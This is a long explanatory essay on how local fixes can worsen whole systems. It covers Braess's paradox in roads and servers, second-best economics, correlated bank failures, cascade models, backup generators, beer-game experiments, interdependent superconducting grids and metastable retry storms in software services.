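If travel times rise in a straight line with traffic, a new road can lengthen trips by at most one third, as it does at 4,500 drivers. Lu and Miller (2026), in *Braess' Paradox in Uniform Affine Grid Networks*, derive a smaller maximum for street grids, about 21% when the grid is large and square. They also counted the new links that could cause the paradox in grids of up to 100 by 100 blocks, where all streets are alike and lead toward the destination. At most about 4% of the possible links could cause it at any traffic level, and none could in square grids smaller than 7 by 7.

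Other evidence on how common the paradox is is mixed. Moreira and Zverovich generated random versions of Braess's network, with road classes from motorways down to local streets. In most of their settings, fewer than 1% of these networks allowed the paradox, though they warn against treating this as an estimate for real roads. They also cite a proof by Valiant and Roughgarden that large random networks very probably contain links whose removal would speed up traffic at some level of demand. Both results can hold because any one new road is unlikely to do harm, but a large network has many roads. In *The Price of Anarchy in Transportation Networks* (2007), Youn, Gastner and Jeong looked for harmful links on maps of real cities. They modeled a single journey at a single traffic level in each city and found seven such links in London and twelve in New York.

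Moreira and Zverovich repeat a 1970 report that large road investments in the centre of Stuttgart brought the expected improvement only after the city closed a cross-street. Other things may have changed at the same time, so experiments provide better evidence. They have reproduced the effect with people and with a small electrical grid.

The best reason not to worry about the paradox is that its harm is usually modest. *When is selfish routing bad?* (2017) notes that the worst cases need finely tuned traffic, and cites an estimate that total travel time in Singapore was at most 1.11 to 1.22 times the best possible. But even an improvement that does no harm may not help. In an example from the textbook *Transportation Network Analysis, Volume I* (2025), engineers improve the only congested road in a network, drivers switch to it from another road, and every trip still takes 50 minutes.

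The same arithmetic applies to services. Suppose each order needs a login check and a stock check. Each check can go to a fast server, whose delay grows with its traffic, or to a slow one that always takes 45 milliseconds. At first, the fast login server connects only to the slow stock server, and the slow login server only to the fast stock server. Connecting the two fast servers is like adding the shortcut to the roads. If 4,000 orders arrive and the delays match those on the roads, the new connection increases the time per order from 65 to 80 milliseconds, yet no shop can find a faster route.

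A single owner of all four servers could limit the traffic between the fast ones, but nobody has that authority when each server has a different owner. The one-third limit doesn't apply either, because a server's delay rises much faster than linearly as it nears capacity. According to *When is selfish routing bad?*, the loss from letting everyone choose their own route can grow without limit as the delay curves get steeper.

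### Two flaws that offset each other

Drivers who each act in their own interest can turn a good road into a bad one. A repair that works as intended can also do harm if the fault it removes was limiting another fault.

Suppose a company owns the only cement works in a region. At a price of p dollars, buyers want 100 − p tonnes a day. Each tonne costs $20 to make, and the dust does $50 of damage to the neighbours. The company earns the most by charging $60 and selling 40 tonnes. Buyers and owner together gain $2,400 a day, the neighbours lose $2,000, and the region is $400 a day better off than with no cement.

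A regulator breaks up the cement monopoly. Competition pushes the price down to $20 and sales up to 80 tonnes a day. Buyers gain $3,200 a day, but the neighbours lose $4,000 from the dust, leaving the region $800 a day worse off than with no cement. The monopoly overcharged its customers, but its high price also limited sales and therefore dust.

An environmental regulator who leaves the monopoly alone and taxes cement at $50 a tonne also does harm. The company raises its price to $85 and sells only 15 tonnes, so the net benefit falls from $400 a day to about $338, counting the tax revenue as a gain. If the two regulators act together, the price is $70, sales are 30 tonnes, and the net benefit rises to $450 a day, the highest possible.

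The economists Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster proved the general result, the theory of second best, in 1956. An efficient economy must meet certain conditions, such as every price equalling the cost of making one more unit. Lipsey and Lancaster showed that if one of these conditions cannot be met, the others are "in general, no longer desirable" (quoted in The New Palgrave Dictionary of Economics, 2008). According to the dictionary, the article seems to have shocked economists, who had thought it wise to meet the conditions wherever they could, whether or not the rest of the economy did.

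Their own example was a small country that makes one good, imports two others, and cannot remove the tariff on the second import. *Reflections on the general theory of second best at its golden jubilee* (Lipsey, 2007) summarises the best tariff on the first import. If people tend to use that import together with the home-made good, its tariff should be higher than the fixed one. If it is a substitute for both other goods, its tariff should be lower than the fixed one but above zero. If people use the two imports together, the country should subsidise the first. The textbook answer, a tariff of zero, is not the best in any of these cases.

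The theorem applies only when the parts affect one another. If they don't, each owner can safely follow the textbook rule for that part. Lipsey accepts this exception but knows of few, if any, proven cases in real economies. The size of the flaws also matters. In the cement example, the break-up does harm only if the damage exceeds $20 a tonne. At $10 a tonne, the break-up would raise the net benefit from $2,000 to $2,400 a day.

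The theorem concerns the best attainable arrangement, and a reform can fall short of that and still be an improvement. It therefore does not imply that partial reforms usually fail, as people sometimes assume. In *On Lipsey and Lancaster and Wiens on the theory of second best*, the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz explains that the result is about the ratios at which quantities trade off, so it does not prove that each quantity should move away from its ideal value. He adds that if people measure closeness to the ideal by things that are good in themselves, getting as close as possible may well be right. For a service ecosystem, that would mean counting the hours that users lose, since those hours can rise while the number of known faults falls.

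Yew-Kwang Ng gave a more practical defence of partial reform in 1977. Suppose an official can adjust one policy and knows that a flaw elsewhere has shifted its best setting, but not in which direction. If losses grow faster the further a policy is from its best setting, a step in the wrong direction does more harm than an equal step in the right direction does good, so on average the official does best by staying with the textbook rule. Lipsey replies that losses need not grow in this way, and gives a tariff example in which the loss curve flattens once the tariff is high. Lipsey (2012) returns to the dispute in *A Critique of Ng's Third-Best Theory*.

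Lipsey and Ng are closer in practice than their dispute suggests. Lipsey believes that officials can make useful partial improvements if they study each case and look for side effects, and he cites cost–benefit analysis as a method that works. Ng's argument is about an official who knows nothing about the links. An owner who knows of an offsetting fault should use that knowledge, and the order of repairs may then matter. For instance, a slow login service may be the only thing that keeps a sale-day crowd from reaching an undersized stock service all at once. Speeding up logins would then cause an outage unless the stock service were enlarged first.

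### Safer banks that fail together

Some local fixes do harm only because many owners make the same one. Nicholas Beale, David Rand, Martin Nowak and colleagues studied such a case among banks in *Individual versus systemic risk and the Regulator's Dilemma* (2011). A bank lowers its own risk by spreading its money over more kinds of investment, but if all banks spread it in the same way, they end up with the same investments. Harvard Gazette's *A plan for better banking* (2011) describes the resulting regulator's dilemma, in which making individual banks safer may make the financial system more dangerous.

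Suppose there are two banks, and each fails if it loses more than 1 unit of money. They can invest in two assets whose losses are independent. Each asset loses 3 units with probability 1%, 1.2 units with probability 9%, and nothing otherwise. If each bank puts all its money into a different asset, either size of loss makes it fail, so each bank fails 10% of the time. Both fail only when both assets lose money, which happens 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of the time.

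If both banks instead split their money equally between the assets, a single loss of 1.2 costs each bank only 0.6, and both survive. Both fail if either asset loses 3, since each bank then loses 1.5, or if both assets lose 1.2. The probability of this is 1.99% + 0.81% = 2.8%. Each bank's risk of failing drops by nearly three quarters, but the chance that both fail almost triples, because they now hold the same assets and always fail together.

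| | Each bank fails | Exactly one fails | Both fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each bank holds a different asset | 10% | 18% | 1% |
| Both split equally | 2.8% | 0% | 2.8% |
| Three quarters in different assets | 1.9% | 1.8% | 1% |

In the table, the equal split removes an 18% chance of a single failure and adds 1.8 percentage points to the chance of a double failure. It therefore does more harm on average only if a double failure is more than ten times as bad as a single one. That is possible, because after a single failure customers can still go to the other bank, but a regulator would have to argue that a double failure is that bad.

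The size of the losses also matters. If each asset lost 1.2 with probability 10% and never lost 3, the equal split would cut each bank's risk of failure from 10% to 1%, and the chance of both failing would stay at 1%. Spreading money does harm in this example only because some losses are large enough to bankrupt a bank that holds half of the asset.

The table's last row shows a solution, in which each bank puts three quarters of its money into a different asset and one quarter into the other bank's main asset. A bank then survives a single loss of 1.2 on its main asset, which costs it 0.9, and a single loss of 3 on its smaller holding, which costs it 0.75. Each bank is safer than with the equal split, and the chance of a double failure is back to 1%. However, the banks have no reason of their own to pick different main assets. If both chose the same one, they would always fail together, but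 each would still fail 1.9% of the time, so a regulator who looked at one bank at a time would see no difference.

The example leaves out many things, including the loans that banks make to one another, so it cannot show how much variety a regulator should demand. Variety also has a drawback when some alternatives are worse than others. Suppose a hundred shops can rent machines from a hosting company that is down two hours a year or from a rival that is down twenty. If all choose the better company, they lose 200 shop-hours a year, with every shop down at the same time. If half choose the rival, they lose 1,100 shop-hours, but the shops are almost never all down together. Putting every shop with one supplier could easily be the right choice, unless simultaneous failure is much worse than the same hours spread out.

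### Small failures that keep load down

Benjamin Carreras, Ian Dobson and colleagues built a model of a power grid in which even preventing a small failure can backfire. Demand in the model grows a little each year and uses up headroom. Eventually a chance fault overloads a line, the line's power moves to other lines, and some of those overload too. After the blackout, engineers strengthen the lines that overloaded, which restores headroom there, and growth begins to use it up again. Growth pushes the grid toward its critical point and the upgrades push it back, so the grid settles near that point.

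If operators learn to stop the small blackouts without adding capacity, perhaps by shifting power between lines at the last moment, the upgrades those blackouts prompted stop too. The operators' records might look excellent, but demand keeps growing. Ten transformers that share a city's load equally and run at 60% of capacity can lose four without overloading the rest. After ten years of 3% annual growth, they run at 81% and can lose only one. After fifteen years, they run at 93%, and losing one brings down the rest.

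Noël, Brummitt and D'Souza (2013), in *Controlling Self-Organizing Dynamics on Networks Using Models that Self-Organize*, measured the trade-off in a sandpile model like the one Brummitt and colleagues used, where overfull nodes topple and pass load to their neighbours. Every node has three neighbours, and each grain that moves has a 5% chance of disappearing, so each toppling removes 0.15 grains on average. The load would keep rising unless there were an average of 1/0.15, or about 6.7, topplings for every grain that arrives.

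Noël and colleagues then modeled a controller that could only set how often a new grain lands on a node that is already full and so starts a cascade. Each grain still causes 6.7 topplings on average, so rarer cascades must be larger. If 99% of grains start a cascade, the average cascade has about 6.7 topplings. If only 5% do, it has about 133. In simulations with a million nodes, the 5% policy also made the very largest cascades more common. They compare the 99% policy to setting off small avalanches on purpose and the 5% policy to putting out every forest fire.

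If harm were proportional to the number of topplings, the second policy would be better, since it gives many more quiet days for the same total damage. Noël and colleagues therefore tried measures of harm that grow faster than cascade size. In one version, each toppling beyond the ten-thousandth counts about seven times as much as an earlier one, and in the other, harm rises as the size to the power 1.5. They also counted each quiet day as a benefit. For many settings, the policy with the least net harm was between the extremes, allowing some small cascades but not as many as possible.

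The weak point of the argument is its assumption that only failures relieve the pressure. This is false wherever an operator keeps load well below capacity by other means. For example, a company that enlarges its stock service whenever traffic passes 70% of capacity can prevent every small failure it finds without making a large one more likely. Owners can check whether this applies to them by asking what, apart from an outage, makes them add capacity. The model alone cannot show whether real grids behave the same way, but records of real blackouts offer evidence.

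### Backups that add risk

The usual way to prevent a failure is to add a backup. In 2004 the political scientist Scott Sagan, writing about guards at nuclear sites, warned that backups can fail from the same cause as the thing they protect, make a system more complicated, and encourage people to run it closer to its limit. An extra guard might be a thief, or might be asleep for the same reason as the others.

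Imagine a hospital whose generator fails to start 2% of the times the hospital needs it. One failure in ten has a cause that would stop every generator, however many the hospital had, such as contaminated fuel in the shared tank. The risk of a shared failure is therefore 0.2%, and each generator has a 1.8% risk of failing on its own. Each generator after the first also needs switching equipment, which has a 0.05% chance of cutting off the whole supply.

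| Generators | Chance of no power, if failures were independent | With the shared cause | With the shared cause and the switching equipment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| 2 | 0.04% | 0.23% | 0.28% |
| 3 | 0.0008% | 0.20% | 0.30% |

With the shared cause, the third generator removes only a small part of the remaining risk, and the extra switching equipment adds more risk than the generator removes. A planner who assumes the generators fail independently would expect the third to make a blackout fifty times less likely. The second generator is still well worth buying, because it cuts the risk to about a seventh. Sagan's warning matters most for backups after the first few, when an organisation shaken by a recent failure may be most tempted to add more.

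The hospital could instead spend the money on a separate fuel tank for the second generator. If all the shared failures come from fuel, this would cut the chance of no power from 0.28% to 0.09%, much lower than the chance with three generators on one tank. Finding that backups share a cause of failure is a reason to remove that cause, and only sometimes a reason to remove a backup.

People's responses are harder to quantify. If the second generator makes managers confident enough to schedule more surgery during storms, the hospital will rely on its generators more often. It would have to rely on them about seven times as often to lose power as frequently as it did with one generator.

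When the backup is spare capacity, a smaller response from its owner can be enough to make the whole system worse. In Google's example of six clusters that each fail above 5,000 requests a second, a peak of 19,000 leaves room to lose two. If the owner treats the spare clusters as room for growth and lets the peak rise to 29,000, all six are needed. When one fails, failover sends 5,800 requests a second to each of the other five, and they all fail too. The owner may still believe that two clusters are spare. Automatic retries, which are backup attempts at the same request, use up headroom in a similar way.

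### Local and system-wide results

The table compares what an owner or regulator would see in each worked case with what happened to everyone. The row on small failures uses the sandpile's two extreme policies.

| Mechanism | What the local measure shows | What the system measure shows |
|---|---|---|
| Self-interested routing | The shortcut is the fastest route, at 80 minutes against 85 | Every trip takes 80 minutes, up from 65 |
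| Second best | The price of cement falls from $60 to $20 and sales double | The region's net benefit falls from $400 a day to −$800 |
| Making parts alike | Each bank's chance of failure falls from 10% to 2.8% | The chance that both fail rises from 1% to 2.8% |
| Preventing small failures | The share of grains that start a cascade falls from 99% to 5% | The average cascade grows from about 7 topplings to 133 |
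| Redundancy | The chance that all generators fail falls from 0.23% to 0.20% | The chance that the hospital has no power rises from 0.28% to 0.30% |

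## Laboratory experiments with people and physical networks

Calculations show that a shortcut can slow every driver and that paired networks can collapse together, but these results rest on assumptions about how drivers choose routes and how parts fail. Researchers have tested some of these assumptions in laboratory experiments with people playing for money and with physical networks small enough to control.

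### Four players and a delivery delay

In the beer distribution game, which MIT developed for management students, four people run a supply chain that brings beer from a factory through a distributor and a wholesaler to a retailer. Each week, every player adds arriving beer to their stock, reads the incoming order, ships what they can and records what they still owe. They then decide how much to order from the next player up the chain or, at the factory, how much to brew. A case in stock costs $0.50 a week and a case owed costs $1. The players may not talk, and only the retailer sees what customers buy. The prize goes to the team with the lowest total cost, so the players have no reason to work against one another.

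Each player starts with 12 cases in stock, and 4 cases a week move through the chain. In week 5 customers begin to buy 8 cases a week, and demand stays at that level. Beer takes at least four weeks to arrive, so a retailer who immediately orders 8 cases still receives only 4 a week through week 8. By then the retailer has run out of stock and owes customers 4 cases. To get back to 12 in stock, the retailer must order 16 cases more in total than customers buy. It is therefore reasonable to order more than 8 cases a week for a time, but the wholesaler cannot tell that part of the increase is temporary.

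Real players made the swelling in orders much worse. *Modeling Managerial Behavior* (Sterman, 1987) analysed 11 games with 44 players, a mixture of students and executives. Customers never bought more than 8 cases a week, but the average peak order was 15 cases for retailers, 19 for wholesalers, 27 for distributors and 32 for factories. Orders then collapsed as the delayed beer piled up. The average team's costs were $2,028, compared with $204 in a simulation that used a simple ordering rule with well-chosen settings and the same limited information.

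The players' main mistake was to neglect beer that was already on its way. If a factory is 10 cases short, and each week its manager orders two thirds of the shortage on top of normal orders, then after three weeks without a delivery the manager has ordered 20 extra cases to fill a gap of 10. Sterman compares this to a diner who orders another meal every time the waiter passes. He estimates that the average player accounted for only about a third of the beer on order. When a distributor's orders rose from 4 cases to 20, one factory player who ignored the beer on order entirely raised orders from 4 to 50. Another factory player, who counted all of it, raised orders by only 85% as much as the distributor had, which shows that one careful player can dampen a swing that began elsewhere.

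After the game, most players guessed that customer demand had risen and fallen in a wave, and many were shocked by how steady it had been. This fits Forrester's claim that people look for causes in the wrong part of a system. The sample probably understates the swings slightly, because Sterman discarded 37 of 48 games, mainly for bookkeeping errors, and the games with the largest swings tended to have the most errors.

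Sterman doubts that real managers forget what they have ordered, but he thinks a similar problem arises in markets where many firms respond to the same shortage and none can see what its rivals have on order. Automatic software could make the players' mistake more literally. A program that checks every minute whether a service is overloaded, but ignores servers that are still starting up, will keep adding servers long after it has added enough.

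### When players know what customers will buy

Sterman's players had not been told what customer demand to expect, so surprise could have explained the swings in their orders. Croson and Donohue (2006), in *Behavioral Causes of the Bullwhip Effect*, removed that explanation by telling everyone that weekly demand was equally likely to be any whole number from 0 to 8. Players could have avoided amplifying the variation by passing on the orders they received. But in 11 chains of students, orders became more variable at 82% of the steps up the chain. In four teams from a logistics association, the figure was 75%, even though many members already knew the game. Croson and Donohue also replaced Sterman's winner-take-all prize with a bonus of up to $20 that rose as a team's costs fell relative to other teams', and the swings persisted.

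They then let another 44 students see every player's stock on screen. Amplification fell to 69% of the steps, a drop that was significant in one statistical test but not in another. Most of the benefit went to players far from the customer. The variance of orders, a measure of how widely they swing, fell by 52% for distributors and 37% for factories, but by only 6% for retailers and 9% for wholesalers. Nearly all the players still gave too little weight to beer on order, so the extra information seems to have helped suppliers anticipate their customers' mistakes without preventing them. More information can also distract players. Steckel, Gupta and Banerji (2004), in *Supply Chain Decision Making*, found that shorter delays made chains more efficient, but that sharing retail sales figures did not always help, especially when demand kept changing.

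Croson, Donohue and colleagues simplified the game in *Order Stability in Supply Chains* so that all 160 participants knew customers would buy exactly 4 cases every week. The basic version began with no stock and 4 cases moving through every stage, so a team whose members always ordered 4 would have incurred no costs. Yet 72% of players ordered some other amount before anything had changed, and most of them ordered more. Several explained that they wanted a cushion in case their teammates made errors. But a supplier with no stock could not fill the extra order, so trying to guard against swings helped start them. Factory orders peaked at 215 cases on average, even after the researchers excluded two outlying teams.

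In the basic version, the median standard deviation of a player's orders, roughly how far they strayed from their average, was 15.7 cases. It fell to 5.4 when the researchers announced the best ordering rule to everyone. In another version, each person played with three computer programs that followed the rule. The median was 1.7, compared with 3.9 for retailers in the basic version, who also faced steady orders. Even so, only 9 of the 40 people in this version ordered 4 cases every week.

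Spare stock worked without any announcement. When each player began with 12 cases, the median standard deviation fell to 3.8 and the median team cost fell from $9,151 to $1,890. The stock absorbed small errors that would otherwise have left a supplier owing cases, though storing the team's 48 cases for the whole game would cost $1,152. The saving also depends on the game's prices, which make a case owed twice as expensive as a case in stock, so a service whose customers can wait would gain less from spare capacity.

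### Practice, conversation and AI players

Most of these players were new to the game and could not talk to one another, whereas people who run real services have years of practice and can talk to one another. In Fu and Gonzalez's experiments, performance improved significantly with repeated practice. Wu and Katok (2005) varied both training and communication in *Learning, communication, and the bullwhip effect*. Orders became steadier when players first gained hands-on experience and then planned a strategy together. Training alone improved players' understanding of the game but not the supply chain's results.

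The swings are therefore probably larger among beginners who cannot talk to one another than among experienced operators who can telephone one another. The difference may be smaller when the services have many owners, because the shoe seller can call the stock company but has no contact with the other ninety-nine shops that order from it.

*How LLM Ordering Agents Respond to Imperfect Typhoon Warnings* (2026) summarises trials in which language-model agents, like people, undercounted goods on order. Agents that negotiated with each other could reduce the swings in orders. In one of these studies, orders varied widely when the same game was repeated. *Reliability and Effectiveness of Autonomous AI Agents in Supply Chain Management* (2026) also reports that AI agents can make different decisions even when demand and stock levels are identical. Steady demand and fixed instructions would therefore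 not guarantee steady orders in a supply chain run by such agents.

### Route choices that get worse with experience

Beer-game players can lower their team's costs by correcting a mistake, but in Braess's paradox a new link slows everyone down even though each driver is choosing well. Rapoport, Kugler and colleagues (2009) tested whether people behave as the paradox predicts in *Choice of routes in congested traffic networks*. In two experiments on networks of different shapes, large groups of people repeatedly and independently chose routes for money.

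With experience, players converged on the routes that theory predicts for the enlarged network rather than returning to their old ones, and their earnings fell sharply. In the example of the 4,000 drivers, this would mean that the shortcut gradually filled as drivers gained experience. More information did not help. Gisches and Rapoport showed some players everyone's routes and payoffs and others only their own payoffs, and in both cases the group's choices converged on the predicted ones.

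A beer game player who orders too much benefits from learning to count deliveries on their way, but a driver who learns more about the network only becomes more certain that the shortcut is the best choice, so improvement requires someone to close the link, charge for it or enforce an agreement. Players in the route-choice experiments chose alone, so the results do not show whether a group that could negotiate would do better.

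Many services use software that routes each request to whichever server has been responding fastest. This software would probably behave like the experienced players, because it responds to measured delays and isn't designed to take a slower route to benefit other companies' customers.

### Springs, circuits and power lines

Braess's paradox can occur without people. In 1991 Joel Cohen and Paul Horowitz described a mechanical version in which cutting a string makes a hanging weight rise. Suppose a weight hangs from two springs, one below the other, joined by a 1 cm string. Each spring is 20 cm long and stretches another 20 cm under the full weight, so the weight hangs 81 cm below the ceiling. Two 45 cm safety strings hang slack. One runs from the ceiling to the top of the lower spring, and the other from the bottom of the upper spring to the weight.

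When someone cuts the short string, the safety strings tighten and the springs hang side by side. Each carries half the weight and stretches only 10 cm, so the weight hangs 45 + 30 = 75 cm below the ceiling, 6 cm higher than before. The springs correspond to the narrow roads, the safety strings to the wide roads and the short string to the shortcut. As on the roads, the effect depends on the load. If the weight is half as heavy, cutting the string lowers it from 61 cm to 70 cm below the ceiling.

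Cohen and Horowitz also described electrical circuits with the same property, in which an extra path makes it harder for current to get through. Ordinary resistors cannot produce this effect, so the circuit needs components whose resistance changes with the current. In a power grid, a new line can push more power onto a line that is already heavily loaded. In 2022 Benjamin Schäfer and colleagues demonstrated the paradox in a small alternating-current grid in the laboratory. Unlike the drivers, a grid operator is a single organisation that can simulate a new line before building it and switch it off if it does harm.

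### Two superconductors that fail together

Theorists studied interdependent networks, in which each network needs the other, for over a decade before anyone built one in a laboratory. They could not test the theory on real infrastructure because researchers cannot control power grids and telephone systems, as *Dynamics of cascades in spatial interdependent networks* (2023) notes. Bonamassa, Gross and colleagues built such a system in *Interdependent Superconducting Networks* (2022) from superconductors, materials that carry current without resistance when cold enough. They placed one tiny grid of 31 by 31 strips on top of another, with a thin film between them that conducts heat but not electricity.

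When the researchers warmed either grid alone, it lost its superconductivity gradually, at around 3 degrees above absolute zero, and recovered along the same path as it cooled. When they sent a large enough current (about 15 millionths of an ampere) through both grids at once, the grids stopped superconducting abruptly and at the same temperature. A segment that stops superconducting gives off heat, which can disable the segment facing it in the other grid. The current there takes other paths and overloads more segments, whose heat then disables more of the first grid. The rerouted current provides the links within each network, and the heat provides the dependency between them.

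The grid that failed at the lower temperature on its own determined when both failed. Recovery was harder than failure because the failed segments kept heating one another, so the pair had to become colder than either grid would have needed to alone. In Bonamassa and colleagues' computer model of the experiment, the resistance of a pair just past the point of collapse stayed almost constant for a long time while failures spread back and forth between the grids, so monitoring resistance alone would have given little warning.

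This is strong evidence that the predicted collapse can happen in real, imperfect materials. It is much weaker evidence about whether a given pair of services would collapse. The model requires a cluster that spans the network, which fits these grids better than it fits power stations that can run alone, because a grid loses its resistance only when an unbroken superconducting path crosses it. Coupling strength also matters, since the same two grids failed gradually at low currents.

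The experiment's findings may extend beyond pairs of networks. *From Interdependent Networks to Two-Interactions Physical Systems* (2025) reports the same abrupt failure and delayed recovery in a single superconducting grid, where heat spreads from one part to another. One company's servers could have a similar combination of interactions if they take over one another's load and also need one another's data to run. Nobody intervened while the superconductors were failing, but engineers can respond to a server failure by disconnecting a service, turning away requests or restarting servers a few at a time.

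## Software services that overload one another

The paired superconducting grids had to get colder to recover than they were when they failed. Similarly, a load that software carried easily before a fault can keep it down after the fault has gone. In *Metastable failures in distributed systems*, Bronson, Aghayev and colleagues (2021) named this a metastable failure, an overload that sustains itself after its trigger has ended. Drawing on a decade of running very large systems, they argued that it can happen without broken hardware or software bugs, and that the root cause is often a feature that makes a system more efficient or reliable, such as a cache or automatic retries.

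### From a short dip to a lasting overload

*Metastable Failures in the Wild* (Huang, Magnusson and colleagues, 2022) develops the idea using three states. A stable service recovers from any temporary overload once the cause has gone. A vulnerable service works normally, but a large enough overload can tip it into the failed state. A failed service stays overloaded and does little useful work. The trigger is the event that starts the overload, and the sustaining effect is the feedback that keeps it going.

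Huang and colleagues give the example of a service that can handle 1,000 requests a second and receives 700. Another program begins to compete for its machines, and capacity drops to 600, so a queue grows by 100 requests a second. Once the wait is longer than callers allow, their software sends each request again, and the load doubles to 1,400. The competing program then stops and capacity returns to 1,000, but 1,400 requests a second are still arriving. Answers are still late, so callers keep retrying, and the service keeps failing even though customers are making only 700 new requests a second, as they were at the start.

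The servers stay busy, but they spend much of their time on requests whose callers have stopped waiting. Engineers therefore distinguish throughput, the amount of work a service completes, from goodput, the part that is still useful. In a metastable failure, throughput can be high while goodput is close to zero.

Huang and colleagues prove that a service is stable if

L < C / (A × D)

where L is its normal load, C is its normal capacity, A is the most that the feedback can multiply the load, and D is the most that it can divide the capacity. In the example A is 2 and D is 1, so the service is stable below 500 requests a second. At 490, even if every caller retried, only 980 requests would arrive, and the service would catch up after the trigger ended.

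At 700 requests a second the service is vulnerable, but most small faults do no lasting harm, because a dip must remove at least 300 requests a second of capacity and persist. If callers wait three seconds before they retry, every request that arrives in the first 18 seconds of a dip to 600 requests a second still gets its answer in time. Engineers can prevent the failure by removing the trigger within those 18 seconds. If they take a minute, removing it may no longer help.

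Operators choose to run in the vulnerable state because it is cheaper. Huang and colleagues describe a database that can handle 300 requests a second. With a cache that answers 90% of requests, it can support 3,000. If the cache fails at that load, the database receives ten times the requests it can handle, and its answers arrive too late to be stored in the cache, which stays empty.

### Retries that multiply

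Retries can do much more than double the load. *Timeouts, retries, and backoff with jitter*, from the Amazon Builders' Library, describes a customer request that passes through five layers of services to a database. If the database starts to fail and each layer tries three times, the first layer makes three calls, the next makes nine, and the database receives 3⁵ = 243 requests instead of one. By the formula above, a database that can handle 1,000 requests a second would then be stable only below about four customer requests a second.

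Each of the five owners allows a modest number of tries and sees at most three per request it handles. Amazon usually retries at only one layer, which would limit the increase to threefold. The Amazon Builders' Library notes that retrying only at the top layer has a drawback, because every retry repeats work that the lower layers had already done.

A company that owns all five layers can choose which one retries, but nobody makes that choice for a service ecosystem. If the shoe shop's customer, the shop and the payment company each try three times, the login company, which confirms every buyer, can receive 27 requests for one pair of shoes.

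### Metastable failures in public reports

Huang and colleagues searched more than 600 public incident reports, found 21 metastable failures, and added one from inside Twitter. The 22 cases came from 11 organisations, ranging from Amazon, Google and Microsoft to much smaller companies. Metastable failures caused at least 4 of the 15 major outages at Amazon Web Services in the decade before the study. The outages most often lasted four to ten hours, and one at IBM lasted more than three days. Retries sustained the failure in more than half of the cases. Engineers' errors, such as a faulty configuration change, accounted for about 45% of the triggers, and nearly half of the cases had more than one trigger.

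The 21 cases are less than 4% of the reports searched, but the AWS figure is more than a quarter of the major outages. This fits failures that are uncommon and hard to end. Neither figure is a reliable rate, because companies publish reports mainly on severe incidents. Many reports also lacked detail, so the researchers had to use judgement and marked some cases as only plausible. The count predates the AWS outage of October 2025 and the Microsoft 365 outage of November 2026.

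Two pairs of incidents show how repairs can add to the danger. In 2014 a power loss led to an overload of the locking service that storage servers in Amazon's SimpleDB database had to check in with. The servers retried several times, then gave up and stopped serving data. Engineers later decided that the servers should keep retrying, because giving up seemed to have hindered the recovery. Unlimited retries remove the cap on the feedback in which overload causes retries and retries add load. About a year later, Amazon's DynamoDB database, whose storage servers did not stop retrying, had a similar failure. The earlier decision may have had nothing to do with it, since the databases are different.

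After an outage at Spotify in 2013, engineers added detailed logging to failed requests to understand the retries. During the next load spike, the logging added work to every retry and made the overload worse.

Low traffic can also hide a fault. On the Friday before a long holiday weekend, Microsoft engineers once released code that used too much processing power. Traffic was low, so the service coped until customers came back to work.

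### Failures on test systems

Outage reports cannot show what would have happened if the trigger had been a little smaller, so Huang and colleagues reproduced the failures on test systems. In one test, three copies of a MongoDB database handled about 6,200 requests a second. Callers waited three seconds for an answer and retried up to four times. The researchers then briefly cut the main copy's processing power.

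| Processing power removed | Length of the cut | Requests a second | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 78% | 10 seconds | 6,200 | Recovered |
| 80% | 10 seconds | 6,200 | Stayed down |
| 80% | 9 seconds | 6,200 | Recovered |
| 80% | 10 seconds | 4,200 | Recovered |

When the database stayed down, callers made up to 20,000 attempts a second, and successful requests fell by about 90%, to 600 a second. The database did not recover during the 500-second experiment. Making the cut in processing power one second longer, or two percentage points deeper, was enough to turn a brief slowdown into a lasting failure. An operator who had seen only the first of these cuts would probably have concluded that the database could withstand such faults. Four experiments are too few to locate the boundary exactly, but they show that a small difference in a fault can determine whether the database recovers.

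In another test, researchers put a cache in front of a database and deleted the most popular items from it. At low traffic, the system recovered even when the whole cache was wiped. At higher traffic, smaller losses were enough to keep it down for at least an hour, which the researchers counted as a metastable failure. Letting callers wait two seconds for an answer instead of one made the system less prone to this failure, but callers then took longer to notice a real fault. At the same traffic, a cache that answered 95% of requests was safer than one that answered 80%. The better cache also let the system handle much more traffic, but a system that took on that extra traffic would be vulnerable again.

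Metastable failures can happen without retries. During a peak-load test at Twitter, requests piled up in memory, so the program spent more time on garbage collection, which clears memory it no longer needs. That slowed the requests, and more piled up. Operators cut the load to more than 20% below its level before the peak, but the share of successful requests kept falling until they restarted the service. In the formula's terms, the feedback had reduced capacity instead of adding load. A small program that the researchers wrote to imitate this behaviour failed in the same way, and giving it more memory made it less vulnerable but not safe.

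### Finding the tipping point in advance

Load tests on real services are slow and expensive, so engineers cannot try every combination of traffic, timeouts and queue lengths. *Analyzing Metastable Failures* (Isaacs, Alvaro and colleagues, 2025) proposes narrowing the search with a series of tools. A mathematical model takes seconds, a simulation takes minutes, and an emulator, which runs a stripped-down imitation of the service on real infrastructure, takes hours. Engineers then test the real service only at the settings that looked dangerous in the faster tools.

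The mathematical model tracks how many requests are in the queue and how many are waiting to be retried, and calculates whether each number is likely to rise or fall from each starting point. Both tend to grow above a tipping point and shrink below it.

In their example, a server that can handle 10 requests a second normally receives 5, and callers wait five seconds for an answer and retry up to five times. The researchers simulated a surge to 15 requests a second for ten minutes. With a queue that could hold 150 requests, the server never recovered in the half hour after the surge, although it had twice the capacity needed for its normal load. With a queue that could hold only 35, it recovered. A full queue of 150 takes 15 seconds to clear, so every answer arrives after callers have stopped waiting, whereas a full queue of 35 takes three and a half seconds. A longer queue looks safer because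 it turns fewer requests away.

Alvaro, Isaacs and colleagues (2025) extended the mathematics in *Formal Analysis of Metastable Failures in Software Systems*. A server with a capacity of 10 requests a second and a load of 9.5 still had a full queue 600 seconds after a surge ended, but it recovered quickly when they cut the load to 8. If callers sent each request up to four times, Huang and colleagues' formula would guarantee recovery only below 2.5 requests a second. The formula assumes that every request uses all its attempts, so its limit can be far lower than a particular service needs.

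In standard queueing theory, a queue without retries always clears if the load is below capacity, which may be why textbooks on queues contain little about these failures. Alvaro and colleagues also proved that, in their model, even a service stuck in a retry storm eventually recovers by chance. But the expected wait for recovery rises steeply as the queue gets longer, so for users the failure might as well be permanent.

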